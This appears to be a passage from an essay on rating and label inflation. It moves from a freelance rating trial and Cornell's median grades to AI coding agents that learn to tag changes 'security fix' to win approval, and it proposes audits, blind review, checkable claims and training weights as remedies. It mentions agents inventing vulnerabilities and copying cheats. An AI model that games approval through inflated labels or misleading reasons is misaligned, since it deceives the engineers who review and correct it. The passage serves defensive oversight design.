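A rating scale can also make the top answer harder to give. Garg and Johari (2018), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, analysed a 90-day trial on the same freelance platform where private scores had begun to rise once workers could see their averages. The platform added an optional private question to its feedback form and randomly assigned each client a version of it. One version asked for a number from 0 to 5. Others offered six phrases, ranging in one version from "Terrible" to "Best possible freelancer!" and in another from the worst to the best freelancer the client had ever hired.

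On the numeric scale, 80.6% of ratings were at the top, compared with at most 35.8% on any verbal scale. Telling clients that their answer wouldn't affect the freelancer's score made little difference, which suggests the wording mattered more than the reassurance. Garg and Johari suggest that people feel dishonest calling a mediocre freelancer the best they have ever hired, whereas five stars has come to mean only that nothing went wrong.

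The verbal ratings also seem to have been more informative. Clients who called a freelancer the best they had hired were 1.56 times as likely as average to hire that person again during the trial, compared with 1.18 times for those who gave a 5. Some of this difference is automatic, because the top verbal group was smaller and therefore more select. The numeric scale already identified failures well, since clients who gave less than a 5 almost never hired the freelancer again. The verbal scales added distinctions among the rest. The verbal ratings also agreed better with ratings from other clients, which the researchers used as a rough measure of each freelancer's quality.

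Average ratings on the new scales didn't noticeably rise during the 90 days. But among clients who gave at least ten ratings, the trend implied a rise of up to a full point after 100 ratings. The trial was also private, so it doesn't show what would happen if the answers affected anyone's prospects.

A company could similarly replace "urgent" with "users cannot log in at the moment". A person might hesitate to write that when it was false, but an agent that learns from approvals won't avoid the false claim unless it has been trained to. For an AI proposer, the main benefit of precise wording is therefore that someone can check it.

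### Telling readers how common a grade is

Cornell University decided in 1996 to publish the median grade in each course, so that readers of a transcript could tell a B in a strict course from a B in a lenient one. It also hoped to encourage students to take strict courses. The medians appeared online within about two years, but according to Masci's *Students Question Median Grades*, they didn't appear on transcripts until 2008. For about a decade, students could easily look up which courses were lenient, but employers couldn't get this information from the transcript.

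*Quest for Knowledge and Pursuit of Grades* (Bar and Zussman, 2005) examined more than 800,000 course grades from 1990 to 2004. Before median grades were published, a course's past median had no measurable effect on enrolment. Afterwards, courses with a median one full grade higher, such as an A instead of a B, had about 18% more students. Visits to the website listing the medians peaked when students were choosing courses. Students with high entry scores were less drawn to lenient courses, so publishing the medians may have widened the difference between the groups of students receiving each grade.

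This result comes from intermediate and advanced courses that ran once a year and had at least ten students. When the researchers included courses that ran every semester, the effect became small and statistically insignificant. They argue that many of those courses are compulsory, so students couldn't choose them by grade.

The effect on average grades is less certain. In a rough simulation, changed course choices raised the average by 0.02 points, while the actual average rose by nearly 0.08 points between 2000 and 2004 alone. Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman later attributed more to the policy in *Grade Information and Grade Inflation* (2009), concluding that course choice explains a significant share of the faster rise (quoted in Conversable Economist's *grade inflation evidence from two policies*, 2014). Cornell removed the medians from its website in 2011 but kept them on transcripts.

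In code review, the equivalent of printing the median grade on a transcript would be a note beside the label: "This agent calls 60% of its changes security fixes, and 53% of those were good in the last audit." The engineer should see this note, but an agent that saw the approval rate for each label would know which label to choose to get its changes approved. Hiding the rates isn't enough if the company retrains the agent on its approvals, because training then favours the same labels.

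### Remedies for an AI proposer

The engineer can guard against the label's influence by judging the change before seeing its label. The review system hides the label and description while the engineer records a verdict on the code, then shows the label and allows a second verdict. It logs both verdicts. If the company trains the agent only on first verdicts, a favoured label can't raise a change's chance of approval unless the code itself repeats it.

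With this method, the label can no longer save the engineer any work. If a careful review takes 15 minutes, 1,000 changes take 250 hours. A company could use the method on a random tenth of changes, but the other nine tenths would have no protection. It also fails if the code is full of comments about "hardening", or if an engineer in a hurry records a careless first verdict to see the label.

Two experiments give some support for hiding written reasons. Palta and colleagues found that such reasons made people worse at judging some answers, and Howe and Carroll found the same for an AI evaluator. Neither study tested whether hiding reasons prevents labels from inflating.

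A more ambitious remedy is to replace a label such as "security fix" with a claim that a computer or an expert can check. The agent would name the vulnerability and supply a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. The system would run the test on both versions before the engineer saw the change. False claims would then lead to rejection instead of approval, at least when the test was sound.

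Someone has to build and maintain the test system, and many worthwhile changes have no simple test. The agent might also learn to write tests for invented vulnerabilities, or to propose trivial changes whose claims are easy to prove. The system must run each test on both the old and new code because Qi and colleagues found that agents' tests often pass on the old code too. Their study checked claims that real agents had already made, so it doesn't show whether requiring such claims makes agents' later proposals or reasons more accurate.

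Where claims are hard to check automatically, the company can score labels afterwards against audited worth and include the score in the agent's reward. Suppose an approval is worth 1 to the agent, and "security fix" raises a change's chance of approval from 30% to 90%, a gain of 0.6. Auditors check one in ten changes with that label, and the agent loses 12 for each bad one they find. If $q$ is the chance that a change is good, the label is worth using only when

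$$0.6 > 0.1 \times 12 \times (1 - q),$$

that is, when $q$ is above 50%. A change with a 90% chance of being good would lose only 0.12 on average, so honest labels remain worthwhile.

This score rewards the agent for labels that predict a change's worth, even if the labels are false. The agent could put "security fix" on every change it expects to pass an audit, including good cleanups. The label would then help the engineer decide what to approve, but not which changes to send to a security specialist. A separate penalty for labels that the reference labeller rejects would fix that, but would require more checking. The method also fails if the agent learns to satisfy the auditors instead of writing good changes, and if results arrive months late, the score may reward habits that the current version no longer has.

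Researchers have tried a similar remedy on AI models, rewarding them for accurate confidence. This made the models' confidence more accurate on average but did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A company that scores labels should therefore check that good and bad changes get different labels, as well as that the overall rates are right.

The last measure keeps label-dependent approval out of training. The most direct way is to train only on blind verdicts or audits. An easier way is to weight each approved change by $1/a(l)$, where $a(l)$ is the approval rate of its label. If the engineer approves 80% of security fixes and 50% of cleanups, each approved cleanup counts 1.6 times as much as an approved security fix. In the selection model, the weights cancel the approval rates, so the label shares stay constant instead of shifting to 91% and 9% after five rounds.

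These weights need no extra work from reviewers, but if security fixes really are better, the agent can no longer learn from approvals to propose more of them. The weights also don't repair labels that have already lost their meaning or stop an agent from learning by other routes. Vaid's agents copied cheats from a shared record without any retraining, so the company should also keep the approval log out of the agent's view. In the experiment on invented loan applications, a model rewarded only for its decisions still changed the reasoning it gave. Removing labels from the reward may therefore fail to keep them stable. The evidence for the weights is mathematical and comes from a simple model of retraining, not a trial on a coding agent.

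### A procedure for reviewers

The company should begin before the agent has retrained on any approvals, because it needs a record of how informative the labels were at the start. For every change, approved or rejected, the log should hold:

- the code, the label and the full written reason, as the agent submitted them
- the date, the version of the agent and of the label definitions, and whether the agent could see past decisions
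- who reviewed the change, what that person could see, and every verdict
- the chance that the change had of being audited, the audit result and any later outcome

Each quarter, the company draws changes at random for audit from two groups: those with the favoured label and all the others. Both groups must include rejected changes. The right number depends on how large a decline the company needs to notice. If 90% of changes labelled "security fix" were good at the start, these are the audits needed in each of two quarters for an 80% chance of detecting a fall:

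| Share of good changes falls from 90% to | Audits of that label per quarter |
|---|---|
| 80% | About 200 |
| 70% | About 60 |
| 53% | About 20 |

Sixty audits in each group is a reasonable start. At 20 minutes each, the audits take 40 hours per quarter. If a group has fewer than 60 changes, the auditors check them all.

Three figures then summarise the label. Using the same two quarters as before, they are:

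| Measure | First quarter | Later quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of changes labelled "security fix" | 10% | 60% |
| Approval rate of "security fix" minus that of other changes | 47.2 points | 36.3 points |
| Share of good "security fix" changes minus that of other changes | 44.4 points | 7.5 points |

The first two measures come from the log without extra work, while the third needs audits. With 60 audits in each group, the third's 37-point drop has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14 to 60 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The second has fallen much less, which suggests that the engineer still treats the label as a good sign.

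If a label's share rises by ten percentage points within a quarter, the company should check the labels but not yet allege inflation. Ten is a starting point, and a company whose work varies a lot from quarter to quarter will need a higher figure. A clear fall in the third measure should trigger a full investigation. Between quarters, the company can keep the CUSUM tally of audited security fixes. With an alarm threshold of 10 and 60 audits a quarter, it would get a false alarm about once every four years if 90% of these changes remain good.

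The company should first compare the reference labeller's counts of security fixes among old and new changes. If the labeller's count has risen as much as the agent's, the work has changed. The company should then update what it tells engineers about the label and, if the fixes have also got worse, find out why. If the labeller's count has barely changed, the label has inflated. If the label was uninformative even in the first audits, the company should rewrite the list before blaming the agent.

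While the investigation runs, engineers should know the latest audit figures and give "security fix" no easier path to approval than any other label. If the label has inflated and the company retrains the agent on approvals, the company should first remove the label's influence from training, because this adds no work for reviewers and is easy to reverse. The next remedy is to require a checkable claim for the favoured label alone. Blind review suits changes that could do serious damage. A quota should come last, because it needs a stable mix of work and hides the label's rising share. If the agent isn't retrained on approvals and doesn't see past decisions, it can't be learning from approvals to favour the label, and the company should check whether the cause is a new model version, new instructions or unclear definitions.

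To test a remedy, the company should apply it to a random half of changes and compare what percentage of decisions the audits show to be right in each half. A fall in the label's share isn't enough to show that the remedy worked, because a quota would lower the share even if labels were random. If the remedy raised the percentage of right decisions from 55% to 71%, about 140 audited changes in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A change to training affects every later proposal, so testing it requires two copies of the agent, one retrained the old way and one the new way, working on randomly assigned tasks. Auditors should compare the copies after several rounds of retraining and again a few months later, without feeding the results back into either copy's training.
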